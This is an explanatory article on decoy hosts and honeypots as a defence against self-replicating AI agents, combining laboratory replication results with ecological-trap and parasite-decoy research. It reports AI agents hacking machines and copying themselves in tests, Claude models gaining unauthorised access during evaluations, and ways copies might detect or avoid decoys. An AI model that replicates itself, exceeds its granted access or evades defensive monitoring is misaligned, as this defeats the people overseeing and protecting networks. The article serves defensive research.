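# Decoy hosts and honeypots against self-replicating AI agents that choose their targets

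## AI copies that choose their hosts, and how their spread is counted

A decoy host is a computer that a defender sets up or repurposes so that an intruder will occupy a machine it cannot spread from. Defenders have long used decoys against human attackers and ordinary malware. AI replicators are a newer kind of intruder. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and operate computers. An AI replicator is an AI agent that can set up working copies of itself on other computers, each able to do the same. A host is a computer or account on which a copy can run.

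A replicator that compares machines before attacking one can judge them only by their visible signs, such as the services a machine offers, the hardware it reports and the apparent age of its software. These signs are normally somewhat related to how useful the machine would be. But a defender can change them without changing the rest of the machine, and so make a sealed, monitored computer look like the best target on the network. Attractiveness is how strongly a host's visible signs draw a copy that is choosing a target. Quality is how many further copies the host actually lets a copy produce. A host with high attractiveness and low quality is like what ecologists call an ecological trap, a habitat that animals prefer even though they breed poorly there.

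What a defender can gain from the mismatch depends on how AI copies spread. The first experiments to cover the whole sequence, from break-in to working copy, date from 2026.

### What a copy needs from a host

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a suite of tests that divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the machine that holds them, setting up a copy on other computers, and staying there for long periods. The five leading models they tested managed many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating at the time.

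To be usable, a host has to offer a way in, hardware that can run the model, and enough time before somebody removes the copy. The way in may be a software flaw, a careless setting or a stolen password. Hardware is the tighter constraint. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit Palisade Research, the largest model took up about 119 gigabytes and needed two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), while smaller ones ran on a single GPU. Few servers on the open internet have such hardware, and the researchers expect that finding ones that do and are also open to attack will be the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

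A copy can get around this obstacle by sitting on a weak machine and sending its questions to a model that runs elsewhere. The prototype worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) used hosts without a GPU this way. Models that fit on cheap hardware are also improving. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a nine-billion-parameter model that got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

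The importance of the third requirement, time, also depends on the hardware. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication on GPU servers, and they cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion. Ten days is enough for at least 240 consecutive replications, so a copy on such a network would run out of targets long before it ran out of time. But Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to need days to double in number, so a defender who cleaned a device within a week would remove many copies before they reproduced.

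### Choosing a target and scanning at random

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods, as Guan and colleagues point out, and patching the few flaws those methods exploit has been enough to interrupt them. They waste little by trying addresses at random, because a fixed method either works on a machine or doesn't. An AI agent works out a method for each target, which takes many steps and much computing time, so it wastes more on a badly chosen target.

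A copy that chooses its targets can spread faster without being any better at breaking in. Suppose a network has 90 guarded machines and 10 neglected ones, and an attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time against a guarded machine and 20 per cent against a neglected one. A copy that picks at random produces an average of 0.038 new copies per attempt. A copy that can tell the machines apart well enough to send half its attempts to the neglected ones produces 0.11, almost three times as many.

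A copy gains from choosing its targets only by following signs of which machines are worth attacking, and a defender can fake those signs with decoys. If ten machines in a hundred are decoys, a random scanner hits one on about a tenth of its tries, however tempting the decoys look. A copy that follows signs may hit them far more often, or far less often if it has learned what decoys look like.

### What agents have done in tests

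Air and colleagues gave each agent a single instruction to break into a named machine and set up a working language model there, along with the software through which the model acts. A run succeeded if the new model answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 and Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights anyone can download, in 16 of 48, or 33 per cent each. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15 per cent of all its runs.

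The 81 per cent is also not a rate of self-copying, because Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen runs were replication in the strict sense. In a single demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a virtual machine in Canada. It broke into a second machine in the United States and copied itself there, and its successors went on to Finland and India. The chain of four machines took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. The team also ran the steps repeatedly with a larger Qwen model, starting each later step from a saved earlier success. The rate of working copies was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

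Success rates are rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, passed the test in 2 of 36 runs, and nine months later its successor passed it 29 times. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, told Live Science that this rise was the truly new part of the result (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

Guan and colleagues let the agent choose its own route. They released a prototype worm, driven by an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included servers, workstations and small connected devices. Over fifteen runs of seven days each, the worm on average correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took administrator control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4, in up to seven generations. (The paper describes the 23.1 hosts as 73.8 per cent of the network, but they are 70 per cent of the 33 hosts;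 73.8 per cent is their ratio to the 31.3 flaws.) Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control succeeded, and most failures were due to faulty code written by the model. The worm still spread because other copies retried the difficult machines until one got through.

The copies in those runs did not have to install a language model, since a shared pool of GPUs handled all their queries. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). They warn that the main runs may overstate the speed of spread because they skipped this step.

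In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman experimented with cheaper devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, reached eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and left a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Michael Bailey, who studies worms and networks of hijacked devices at Georgia Tech, objects in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that this is not full propagation and that the break-in was trivial.

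The Palisade study has drawn the same objection. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less frightening result in a company with even moderate monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new host is very conspicuous. Both research teams concede that their targets were easy to attack. The Palisade targets had one easy flaw each and no defences. In the Guan network, every machine had at least one flaw and none ran detection software. Guan and colleagues themselves call this density of flaws artificial. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, therefore treats the worm as better evidence of adaptation than of stealth, and notes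 that patching, isolating hosts and revoking passwords still block its paths.

Because these defences are weak, neither study shows how well a replicator can pick out the few good hosts on a network where most are bad, which limits what the studies can tell us about decoys. An agent with only one target has no choice to make, and a bad choice does an agent little harm when it is surrounded by vulnerable machines.

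As of mid-October 2026, no public report had described AI copies that kept spreading by themselves outside laboratories. O'Reilly knew of no case in May. In October, Anthropic stressed that its experiments had not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. The closest events were the break-ins described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A replicator needs access first, but it must do more to produce a working copy.

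### Host types and the spread matrix

Epidemiologists have a standard measure of whether something that copies itself will keep spreading. If all hosts are alike, it is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it. Each generation tends to be larger than the last if this number is above 1, and the spread dies out if it is below 1.

Hosts are seldom alike, so a single count of new copies is not enough. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, new infections must be tracked separately in each group. For AI copies, each group is a type of host with the same defences and resources. The spread matrix is a table with one row and one column per type. The entry in row i, column j is the expected number of new copies that one copy on a host of type j makes on hosts of type i. Epidemiologists call this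 the next-generation matrix, and the method comes from Diekmann and colleagues. *Complex responses to movement-based disease control*, a study of livestock trading, uses the same layout and takes the matrix's dominant eigenvalue as the reproduction number.

If x lists the number of copies on each type of host, and K is the table written as a matrix, then Kx lists the copies in the next generation. Repeating this multiplication usually brings any starting mixture to fixed proportions, and from then on each generation is the same multiple of the one before. That multiple is the reproduction number, R, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of K.

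This example reuses the invented network of 90 guarded and 10 neglected machines. As before, copies send half their attempts to each type, and succeed 2 per cent of the time against guarded machines and 20 per cent against neglected ones. Suppose also that a copy on a guarded host gets 5 attempts before the defenders remove it, and a copy on a neglected host gets 12.

| | Made by one copy on a guarded host | Made by one copy on a neglected host |
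|---|---|---|
| New copies on guarded hosts | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| New copies on neglected hosts | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| All new copies (the host's quality) | 0.55 | 1.32 |

R is 1.25 here. One can check this with eleven copies, one on a guarded host and ten on neglected hosts. They produce 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 copies on guarded hosts and 0.50 + 12.00 = 12.50 on neglected ones, 1.25 times the starting number on each type of host.

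A simple average over the hosts understates how well copies spread on this network, because most copies are on neglected hosts. Averaged over all hundred machines, a copy produces only 0.63 new ones, which would imply that any outbreak dies out. But neglected hosts, a tenth of the network, hold ten of every eleven copies once the spread has settled. A copy on a neglected host produces an average of 1.20 new copies on other neglected hosts, which is enough by itself to keep R above 1. If the defenders made all 90 guarded machines impregnable, R would fall only from 1.25 to 1.20. If they instead found copies on the 10 neglected machines sooner, so that each copy got 9 attempts instead of 12, R would fall to 0.95.

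The choice of target matters as much in this example. If the copies had picked machines at random, with the same defences, flaws and agent skill, nine in ten attempts would have gone to guarded hosts and R would have been 0.33. A decoy host adds another host type to the table. Its column is all zeros if nothing gets out of it, and each attempt it draws is one that real hosts do not receive.

R measures spread per generation, regardless of how long a generation takes. A replicator that needs an hour per copy may have the same R as one that needs three days, although defenders have far more time to respond to the slower one.

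### Spread that dies out can still be large

A cascade with R below 1 ends, but it may first pass through many machines. In the one-type case, the first copy makes R copies on average, these make R² between them, and so on. Counting the first copy, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1−R). That is 2 copies for R = 0.5, 10 for R = 0.9, and 100 for R = 0.99. A defender who lowers R from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore prevents nine tenths of the expected copies, even though R was already below 1.

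The total is an average over uneven outcomes. If the number of new copies per copy follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent chance events), then at R = 0.9 about 41 per cent of cascades never get past the first copy, and a few long ones raise the mean to ten. The formula also sets no limit on the supply of fresh hosts, so it overestimates the total on a small network.

With several types of host, the number of copies also depends on where the first one lands. In the version of the example with R = 0.95, the one-type formula gives 20 copies. The full matrix gives 12 if the first copy lands on a guarded host and about 21 if it lands on a neglected one.

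### Whether anyone has measured R for AI copies

Nobody appears to have published a spread matrix for AI replicators. The entries are hard to obtain even for human diseases. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* reconstructed a two-by-two matrix for low-risk and high-risk settings. The researchers had estimates of the total new cases each group caused, but they had to assume the relative size of contact in the high-risk group to divide those cases between the two settings.

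With AI copies, it is also harder to decide what counts as a new infection. *The Failure of R0* shows that the next-generation method depends on the modeller's judgement about which infections are new, and that different choices give different values of R, though all of them cross 1 at the same point. When GLM-5.2 places a small model on a device and the small model cannot spread further by itself, the device holds no replicator under the definition used here, and its column in the next-generation matrix is all zeros. When Claude installs Qwen, any further spread from that device depends on Qwen's abilities, not Claude's, so a careful modeller would treat the two models as separate types even on identical machines.

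The Guan experiments come closest to providing the necessary data, because their logs record which copy produced which on a network with 28 machines without GPUs and 5 designated as GPU hosts. However, a simple average over the finished runs would be worthless, because every occupied host except the first has exactly one parent. Any run with 20.4 newly occupied hosts and one starting host would therefore give 20.4/21.4, or 0.95 new hosts per occupied host. An estimate of R would have to use either the early part of each run, when unoccupied machines were still plentiful, or separate data for each host type on attempts, successes and time until removal. The Guan experiments have no data on removal times, because no defender was removing anything.

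## Ecological traps: preferred places where animals do badly

For half a century, ecologists have studied what happens to populations whose members choose to live where they do badly. Their vocabulary fits decoy hosts closely, and their models show how a few attractive but poor habitats can cause a whole population to decline.

### Sources, sinks and two kinds of trap

A source is a habitat where births exceed deaths, so its population grows without newcomers and the surplus can settle elsewhere. A sink is a habitat where deaths exceed births, so its population dies out unless animals keep arriving. Both terms describe habitat quality, not where animals prefer to live.

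An ecological trap is a habitat that animals like at least as much as better ones, even though they survive or breed worse there. A perceptual trap is a good habitat that animals avoid. Patten and Kelly proposed that term in 2010 and gave the lesser prairie-chicken as an example. Hens avoid grassland where ranchers have killed the shrubs with herbicide, but those that nest there raise broods about as successfully as hens elsewhere.

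| | Animals prefer it, or like it as much as better places | Animals avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | Source that animals readily settle | Perceptual trap |
| **Low quality** | Ecological trap | Avoided sink |

A habitat can be a trap even if animals there leave enough successors to replace themselves, because a trap only has to be worse than the alternatives. A wood where each bird leaves 1.1 successors is not a sink, but it is a trap if the birds pass over a neighbouring wood where each would leave 1.5. *Ecological traps* notes that some definitions count only preferred habitats poor enough to make a population decline. A sealed decoy host that attracts copies fits either definition, since a copy inside it leaves no successors. A real host that its owner has made to look like a decoy would be a perceptual trap.

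### How a cue comes apart from quality

An animal can't check in advance how many of its young will survive in a place, so it relies on cues such as the density of shrubs. Natural selection has favoured the cues that predicted success in the past. If people suddenly change the environment, a cue may stop predicting success while the animals keep following it. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002) calls this an evolutionary trap, whatever the animal is deciding. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap in which the animal is choosing a habitat.

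*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes three ways a trap can form. The cue animals use to choose habitat may grow stronger while the habitat's quality stays the same, as when a restoration project plants shrubs in a poor area until it looks like a good one. Quality may fall while the cue stays the same, as when foresters spray a wood with insecticide and the leaves stay green but the nestlings have too few insects to eat. Or both may change at once. If the poor habitat ends up looking as good as the better one, animals settle in either, and Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. If it looks better, animals prefer it, and they call this a severe trap. They expect severe traps to do more damage because they draw animals out of good habitat.

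Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, and some asphalt polarises light so strongly that a road attracts them more than a stream does. Females lay their eggs on the road, and every egg dies. Suppose that a female who lays in water leaves an average of 1.2 daughters that survive to lay eggs (an invented figure). If a share p of the females choose the road, the average across all females falls to 1.2 × (1 − p), and the population shrinks once p exceeds one sixth. The road's area doesn't affect this threshold, so a road that covers 1 per cent of a valley can still make the population shrink if it attracts more than a sixth of the females.

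Chestnut-collared longspurs, a grassland bird, illustrate the equal-preference trap. Males arrived at the same time in native grassland and in fields of an introduced plant, which suggests they liked both equally. But predators took more nests in the introduced vegetation, and nestlings there grew more slowly.

For indigo buntings, more forest edge strengthened the cue that attracted them and lowered the quality of the habitat. Weldon and Haddad cut clearings in a forest, some with much more edge than others. Older males held territories in the clearings with the most edge and returned to them more faithfully, but birds that nested there raised fewer young, probably because nest predators are also drawn to sharp edges. A tempting but sealed decoy host likewise combines a stronger cue with lower quality.

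### What counts as evidence

The term "ecological trap" goes back at least to a 1972 paper by Dwernychuk and Boag on ducks that nested among gulls on islands. The ducks' eggs hatched well, but many of the ducklings then died. If the ducks nested there because the place was good for eggs, they failed to account for whether their ducklings would survive.

Robertson and Hutto don't accept this as a demonstrated trap, because the study never measured whether the ducks preferred to nest near gulls. They ask for evidence that animals liked a habitat at least as much as another and survived or bred less successfully there. Of 45 papers that claimed to show a trap or were cited as showing one, only eight measured preference in a reasonable way and only five met all the criteria, two of them without replicated plots.

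Most of the failures came from confusing preference with something easier to count. Eighteen papers relied on how densely animals lived in each habitat, but a poor habitat can be crowded because dominant animals have driven weaker ones into it. Five papers used artificial nests, which can show where predators hunt but not where a bird would have settled. As evidence of preference, Robertson and Hutto give more weight to the order in which migrants occupy habitats, whether territory holders return, and experiments that offer animals a choice. A trap must also harm the animals that prefer it. Female goldeneyes, a kind of duck, preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable penalty.

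Likewise, in a test of decoy hosts, an agent that sends half its attempts to decoys prefers them only if decoys make up less than half of the machines it can attack.

Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, later found more cases, with clear evidence of a trap in 44 of the 594 papers they searched. The search took in every paper that cited one of five core works on the subject, so 44 out of 594 isn't a success rate. Across the 27 papers whose results could be pooled, survival or breeding success differed between the trap and the alternative by an average of 1.3 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.7). Traps that arose from a stronger cue alone did significantly more harm than the rest. Robertson and colleagues also conclude that severe traps are worse than equal-preference traps, but the support for this is weaker because the two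 groups' confidence intervals overlap.

*Ecological traps* points out that field studies have mostly covered a few neighbouring patches of habitat. Most of what is known about how a trap affects a whole population therefore comes from models.

### How an attractive sink drains a source

In *Effects of an Attractive Sink Leading into Maladaptive Habitat Selection*, Delibes, Gaona and Ferreras (2001) modelled a source and a sink with room for 100 breeding animals between them. In each time step some adults die and leave vacancies. Surviving young fill the vacancies in the preferred habitat first, and those born there have priority. The remaining young fill the vacancies in the other habitat, and any that find no place die.

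A small example shows how much the preference matters. Suppose the source has 40 places and the sink has 60, each occupied by one animal. If no animals moved between them, the source population would grow by 10 per cent per step and the sink population would shrink by 10 per cent. After one step, the source would have 4 more animals than places, and the sink would have 6 empty places.

If animals avoid the sink, they fill the source's vacancies first, and the source stays at 40. The 4 spare animals move to the sink in every step, which sustains 40 there, and the total settles at 80. If animals prefer the sink, they fill its 6 vacancies first, and the source drops to 38. A smaller source has fewer animals to spare, but the sink still takes 6 in every step. After ten steps the source is down to about 8 animals, while the sink still holds 60. Soon afterwards the source can't make up the sink's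 losses, and the whole population dies out. The two versions differ only in which habitat animals fill first.

Let a be the growth factor in the source and b the factor in the sink. In a full population, the source's surplus just covers the sink's losses when the sink makes up a share (a − 1)/(a − b) of the habitat. With a = 1.1, this threshold is 50 per cent for b = 0.9 and 25 per cent for b = 0.7, which matches the simulations by Delibes and colleagues. The threshold is lower if the source starts partly empty. With b = 0.9, it fell from 50 to 23 per cent when the source started at a quarter of its capacity.

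Such a decline is easy to miss. In the example, the number of animals in the sink stayed at 60 for ten steps. In one of the simulations, which began with both habitats half full, numbers in the sink rose while the source was emptying. A defender who watches only the decoys could similarly miss a change on the real hosts, because captures can hold steady whether the population there is growing or shrinking.

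Delibes and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp threshold depends on their assumptions that animals always fill the preferred habitat first and that the number of places has a fixed limit. If animals had only partial preferences, the decline could be more gradual.

### Why the pull grows as numbers fall

Crowding protects a population from an ecological trap, because animals that arrive late find the preferred places taken and have to use less preferred places, where they do better. Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, worked out what happens when that protection disappears.

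Suppose a trap has 100 territories, where each pair leaves 0.5 successor pairs, and a less popular habitat has 300, where each pair leaves 1.2. With 400 pairs, every territory is in use and the average is 1.03, so the population can sustain itself. If a bad winter leaves 200 pairs, they fill the trap first, so half of them breed there and the average is 0.85. With 100 pairs, all of them breed in the trap and the average is 0.5. Once this population drops below 350 pairs, it keeps falling, although the good habitat could have supported 300 pairs by itself.

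An Allee effect occurs when a population grows more slowly, or shrinks, because it has become small. The usual causes include trouble finding mates, but in Kokko and Sutherland's model the cause is the animals' choice of habitat.

The simulations started with 1,000 animals and then reduced breeding success in the habitat that had been the better one. Each year had a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe that halved survival. When the animals kept their old preference, more than half of the populations were extinct after 200 years if breeding success fell by 35 per cent, and about 90 per cent were extinct if it fell by 40 per cent. No population died out when its animals switched immediately to the habitat that was now better, and these populations typically ended with 400 to 600 animals.

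An Allee effect in the intruder's population would help a defender. Decoys would absorb the largest share of copies at the start of an outbreak or after a clean-up, when few other copies are competing for the most attractive machines. But if later copies skip machines that are already occupied, an occupied decoy would stop absorbing them, so the defender would have to keep emptying it.

### Ways out of a trap

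Kokko and Sutherland tested three ways animals might escape a trap. One is natural selection, in which animals that inherit a preference for the better habitat leave more young. This worked well when inherited preferences varied widely. When they varied half as much, selection was often too slow, and in one set of runs only about a tenth of the populations recovered to a good size. Species with short generations did better than long-lived ones.

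Animals can also learn which habitat to prefer. In the model, a bird that bred successfully kept its preference, and one that failed switched to the other habitat. Learning helped long-lived species more because fewer of their breeders were novices, which have no experience to learn from. If half the adults die each year, half of all breeders are novices, compared with a fifth if a fifth of the adults die.

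The simplest rule, preferring the type of habitat where an animal was born, did best overall. Animals that followed it never went extinct in the simulations, and those with a mild preference did almost as well as animals with perfect knowledge. The rule works because more animals are born in good habitats, so more of them grow up preferring good habitats.

Real populations can be slow to escape an ecological trap. According to Robertson and colleagues, red-legged frogs took 70 years to evolve to avoid an introduced bullfrog that competes with their tadpoles.

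### Traps built on purpose

Most ecologists study traps to protect animals from them. Robertson and colleagues propose using them against unwanted species, and their main example is the removal of more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos islands. Hunters on the ground removed 84 per cent of the goats, and hunters shooting from the air removed another 15 per cent. Earlier campaigns had failed at this stage because the last few animals are very hard to find. The managers therefore caught female goats, fitted them with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" sought out the remaining herds, and hunters followed the signal.

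Some males still stayed hidden, so the managers sterilised Judas goats and gave them hormones that kept them in heat, and their scent drew the wary males out. Robertson and colleagues class an ordinary Judas goat as an equal-preference trap because she is about as attractive as any other goat. They class the hormone-treated "Mata Hari" goat as a severe trap.

Hunters had done nearly all of the killing before the first Judas goat was released, so the campaign is evidence only for using traps to finish off a sparse population. The Judas goat did no harm herself and was useful because she carried a transmitter. This makes her more like a honeypot (a monitored computer system with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect) than a decoy that only absorbs intruders.

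An exaggerated cue may also fail if the other cues are wrong. Male giant jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, apparently because the bottles are much larger than females, but they ignore green bottles. Likewise, a decoy host that reports a very large GPU might deter an agent if its other features suggest an old office printer.

To keep animals from learning or evolving to avoid a trap, Robertson and colleagues suggest combining several cues, varying them over time and between places, and saving the strongest trap for the stage that decides the outcome. They also warn about harm to other species. In the Negev desert, newly planted trees gave predatory birds a perch from which to hunt a lizard that was already critically endangered. Pest controllers also use attractive traps against insects, and some of these resemble a decoy host more closely than a goat does.

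### What carries over to software agents

The main mechanism behind ecological traps also applies to AI agents, because they, like animals, choose by signs, which a defender can fake. Their choice also depends on the alternatives. A decoy has to look better than the real machines around it, so the same decoy may work on one network and fail on another.

The drain on the source only partly applies to self-replicating agents. In the model by Delibes and colleagues, the source empties because its animals die and the young that would have replaced them have gone to the sink. Copies of an agent on real hosts don't die of old age, so unless somebody finds and removes those copies, decoys can slow their spread but can't reduce their number.

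Animals are also easier than agents to fool for long periods. A mayfly inherits its response to polarised light and can't revise it, whereas an agent can change its criteria from one target to the next, or test a machine before installing anything. Agents also have shorter generations. Stojanovic, Webb and colleagues argue in *Extending ecological trap theory to account for mobile animals in dynamic environments* that standard theory assumes permanent traps and animals that cannot escape, and so leaves out nomads that move on when conditions change. An agent that can inspect a machine and leave is more like these nomads than like a nesting bird.

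Animals and AI agents also differ in memory. A mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt never learns what happened to them and can't warn other mayflies, whereas AI copies that can communicate could share a list of suspected decoys. Even if a decoy blocks all outgoing messages, the copy that sent a successor there may notice that the successor never reported back. But copies of one model with the same instructions have the same preferences, so there is little variation for selection to act on, and a decoy that fools one copy will probably fool the others until one identifies it and warns them.

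The birthplace rule, under which copies look for machines like the one they started on, may be the most awkward of these escapes for a defender, because a copy could follow it without learning to recognise decoys. No copy is ever launched from a sealed decoy, so copies following the rule would look for machines like those that had already produced a copy. Against this rule, an unusually tempting decoy would do worse than one that looked like an ordinary real host.

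## Decoy hosts in disease and pest control

Parasites resemble AI replicators more closely than nesting birds do, because a parasite has to find a suitable host before it can multiply. Some animals, plants and cells attract parasites or pests that can't breed in or on them, and researchers have tried to use these decoys against disease and crop damage. The parasite died out in some of these attempts. Other decoys made little difference, and some can help the parasite by feeding the insects that carry it.

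### Snails that parasites cannot use

Schistosomes are parasitic worms that infect about 237 million people. Their eggs hatch in fresh water, and each larva then has less than 24 hours to find a snail of a suitable species, according to *Host preference of field-derived Schistosoma mansoni is influenced by snail host compatibility*. Snails of unsuitable species can prevent this, because a larva may exhaust itself on them or enter one and die there. Parasitologists call this the decoy effect.

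*Potamopyrgus antipodarum as a potential defender against swimmer's itch* (2018) tested mud snails as decoys for a schistosome, a parasitic worm, that normally infects birds and causes an itchy rash in swimmers. The researchers put larvae in dishes with the snails, which the worm can't use as hosts. After 20 hours they found no larvae left in the water, and the parasite had not developed in the snails. But they kept the dishes in an incubator and couldn't follow individual larvae. The snails may have swallowed the larvae, or the larvae may have got into the shells. The larvae may also have died on their own, since 20 hours is most of their lifespan. The empty water is therefore weak evidence that the snails removed them.

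The biology gives a better reason to expect a decoy effect. Once a larva of this kind attaches to a snail, it either infects the snail or dies, so a larva that chooses the wrong snail cannot go on to infect another.

### A virus that died out among trap cells

The closest experimental parallel to a decoy host is in *Virus population extinction via ecological traps* (Dennehy, Turner and colleagues, 2007), a study of phi-6, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). Phi-6 attaches to long hairs on a bacterium that lives on plants. The bacterium normally retracts these hairs to pull itself towards a plant, which also brings the phage close enough to enter the cell. The trap was a mutant bacterium with many extra hairs, which make phages more likely to stick to it, but it can't retract them, so the phages never get in (New York Times, 2007).

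The team began with a mathematical model, which predicted that the phage population would shrink as the number of traps rose and would die out above a certain threshold. They then mixed normal and mutant bacteria in different proportions, added phages, let them replicate, and used a small sample to start the next colony. The experiment confirmed that there was a threshold, above which the phages had disappeared by the start of the third round of colonies.

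Laborjournal's *Schöne Biologie* (2007) reports that neutral bacteria, which the phage couldn't attach to, didn't change the phage's growth. The phage drifts on to the next cell after bumping into a neutral one, but is lost if it sticks to a trap.

An invented example shows how the threshold depends on how sticky the traps are. Suppose each infected cell releases 20 phages that each attach to another cell. The phage population holds steady if one of those 20 reaches a normal cell. If traps and normal cells are equally sticky, traps must make up more than 95 per cent of all cells before the phages decline. If the extra hairs make each trap five times as sticky, the threshold falls to about 79 per cent.

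### From bacteria to blood

Finberg and colleagues tried the same approach in mice, engineering their red blood cells to carry the protein that coxsackie virus B uses to enter cells. Red blood cells make good decoys because they lose their DNA as they mature, and a virus can't replicate without it. In many organs the virus reached only 1 to 10 per cent of its level in normal mice. All the normal mice died within a week of infection, while a third of the engineered mice were still alive after two weeks.

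Turner proposed similar traps for HIV, although he told The New York Times that this was "science fiction at this point". Dominik Wodarz, who studies the ecology of viruses, doubted that a patient could receive enough traps, because a millilitre of blood can contain ten million viruses at some stages of infection. On numbers alone, enough traps may be possible. An adult has about 25 trillion red blood cells, according to *Engineering hematopoietic stem and progenitor cells to generate red blood cells*, or 5 billion per millilitre in five litres of blood. Converting one in a hundred of these cells into traps would provide five traps per virus.

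Access may be a harder problem. Finberg pointed out that traps can catch a virus that circulates in the blood but will never come into contact with one that stays inside cells. A decoy host has the same weakness, because an AI copy that uses a stolen password to go straight to a known server never searches the part of the network where the decoys are.

Building the traps is also difficult. *In vitro characterization of engineered red blood cells as viral traps* explains that mature red blood cells can't make proteins, so researchers have to add the bait to their precursors, which tend to lose it as they mature. The inability to make proteins is also what makes the cells useless to a virus, so researchers can't avoid the problem by using cells that still make them. The bait has a lasting advantage because a virus must still bind to the real receptor, although Turner acknowledged that viruses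 might evolve to avoid the traps.

### Barren stops on the way to the next host

A host that a parasite can't enter may still slow its spread if each visit lowers the parasite's chance of reproducing. Turkington, Morozov and colleagues showed this in *Phage-Resistant Phase-Variant Sub-populations Mediate Herd Immunity* (2019) with HP1c1, a phage of the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*. The phage attaches to a sugar on the bacterium's surface. A gene needed to add this sugar switches on and off at random, so some colonies consist mostly of susceptible bacteria and others mostly of resistant ones.

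The researchers passed the phage through a series of 20 cultures. It spent 50 minutes in each, long enough for one round of replication. They then filtered out the bacteria, diluted the phage tenfold to imitate losses on the way to a new colony, and added it to the next culture. They repeated each series five times.

| Resistant cultures in the series | What happened to the phage |
|---|---|
| None | Rose from about 1 million to 3.9 billion per millilitre |
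| One in four | Rose from about 1 million to 43 million |
| One in three | Fell from about 720,000 to 28,000 |
| Half or two thirds | Died out after 7 to 16 cultures |
| All | Died out within 5 cultures |

The phage lasted through all 20 cultures when a third of them were resistant, but it was declining. The resistant share at which it could just sustain itself must therefore be between a quarter and a third.

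The values that Turkington and colleagues fitted to their data make it possible to check this. About 69 per cent of phages attach to a susceptible bacterium early enough to replicate, and each of these produces 42 new ones. After the tenfold dilution, a susceptible culture therefore leaves about 2.9 times the original number of phages. In a resistant culture, none replicate and a quarter decay, so about 7 per cent of the original number remain after dilution. The phage then needs about two and a half susceptible cultures to make up for one resistant culture, so it should decline once more than 29 per cent of cultures are resistant.

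Most of the loss comes from dilution. If the researchers had transferred the phages without diluting them, one susceptible culture would have made up for eleven resistant ones, and the threshold would have been about 92 per cent. Dilution also explains why neutral cells didn't harm phi-6. The neutral cells were mixed in with normal ones, so a phage lost almost nothing by meeting a neutral cell, while HP1c1 had to spend a whole cycle in each resistant culture and was then diluted again.

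Resistant bacteria would reduce the phage population more if they absorbed phages than if they only failed to support replication. If they bound HP1c1 as readily as susceptible bacteria do but never let it replicate, fewer than 2 phages in 1,000 would still be free after 50 minutes, and having such bacteria in just 11 per cent of the cultures would be enough to make the phage decline. Under these conditions, one culture of absorbing decoys would reduce the phage more than three consecutive cultures that neither absorb phages nor let them replicate.

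An AI agent wastes some time and computing power when it inspects a computer that it can't break into. This loss matters if the agent will soon lose its own host, but hardly matters if nobody is looking for the agent. A convincing decoy host can waste more of both, because the agent completes the break-in and installs a successor that can't spread.

### Cattle as decoys for mosquitoes

Malaria parasites can't develop in cattle. Since many mosquitoes bite both cattle and people, keeping livestock near a village should draw some bites away from people. Health authorities once recommended this practice, called zooprophylaxis. The opposite effect, in which livestock increase malaria, is called zoopotentiation.

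Saul (2003), in *Zooprophylaxis or zoopotentiation*, used computer simulations and found that which effect is stronger depends largely on how often mosquitoes die while searching for a host.

To spread malaria, a mosquito has to bite an infected person, survive until the parasite has matured inside it, and then bite another person. If cattle took half of all bites, both of these bites would be on people only a quarter of the time, so malaria transmission would fall by three quarters if nothing else changed.

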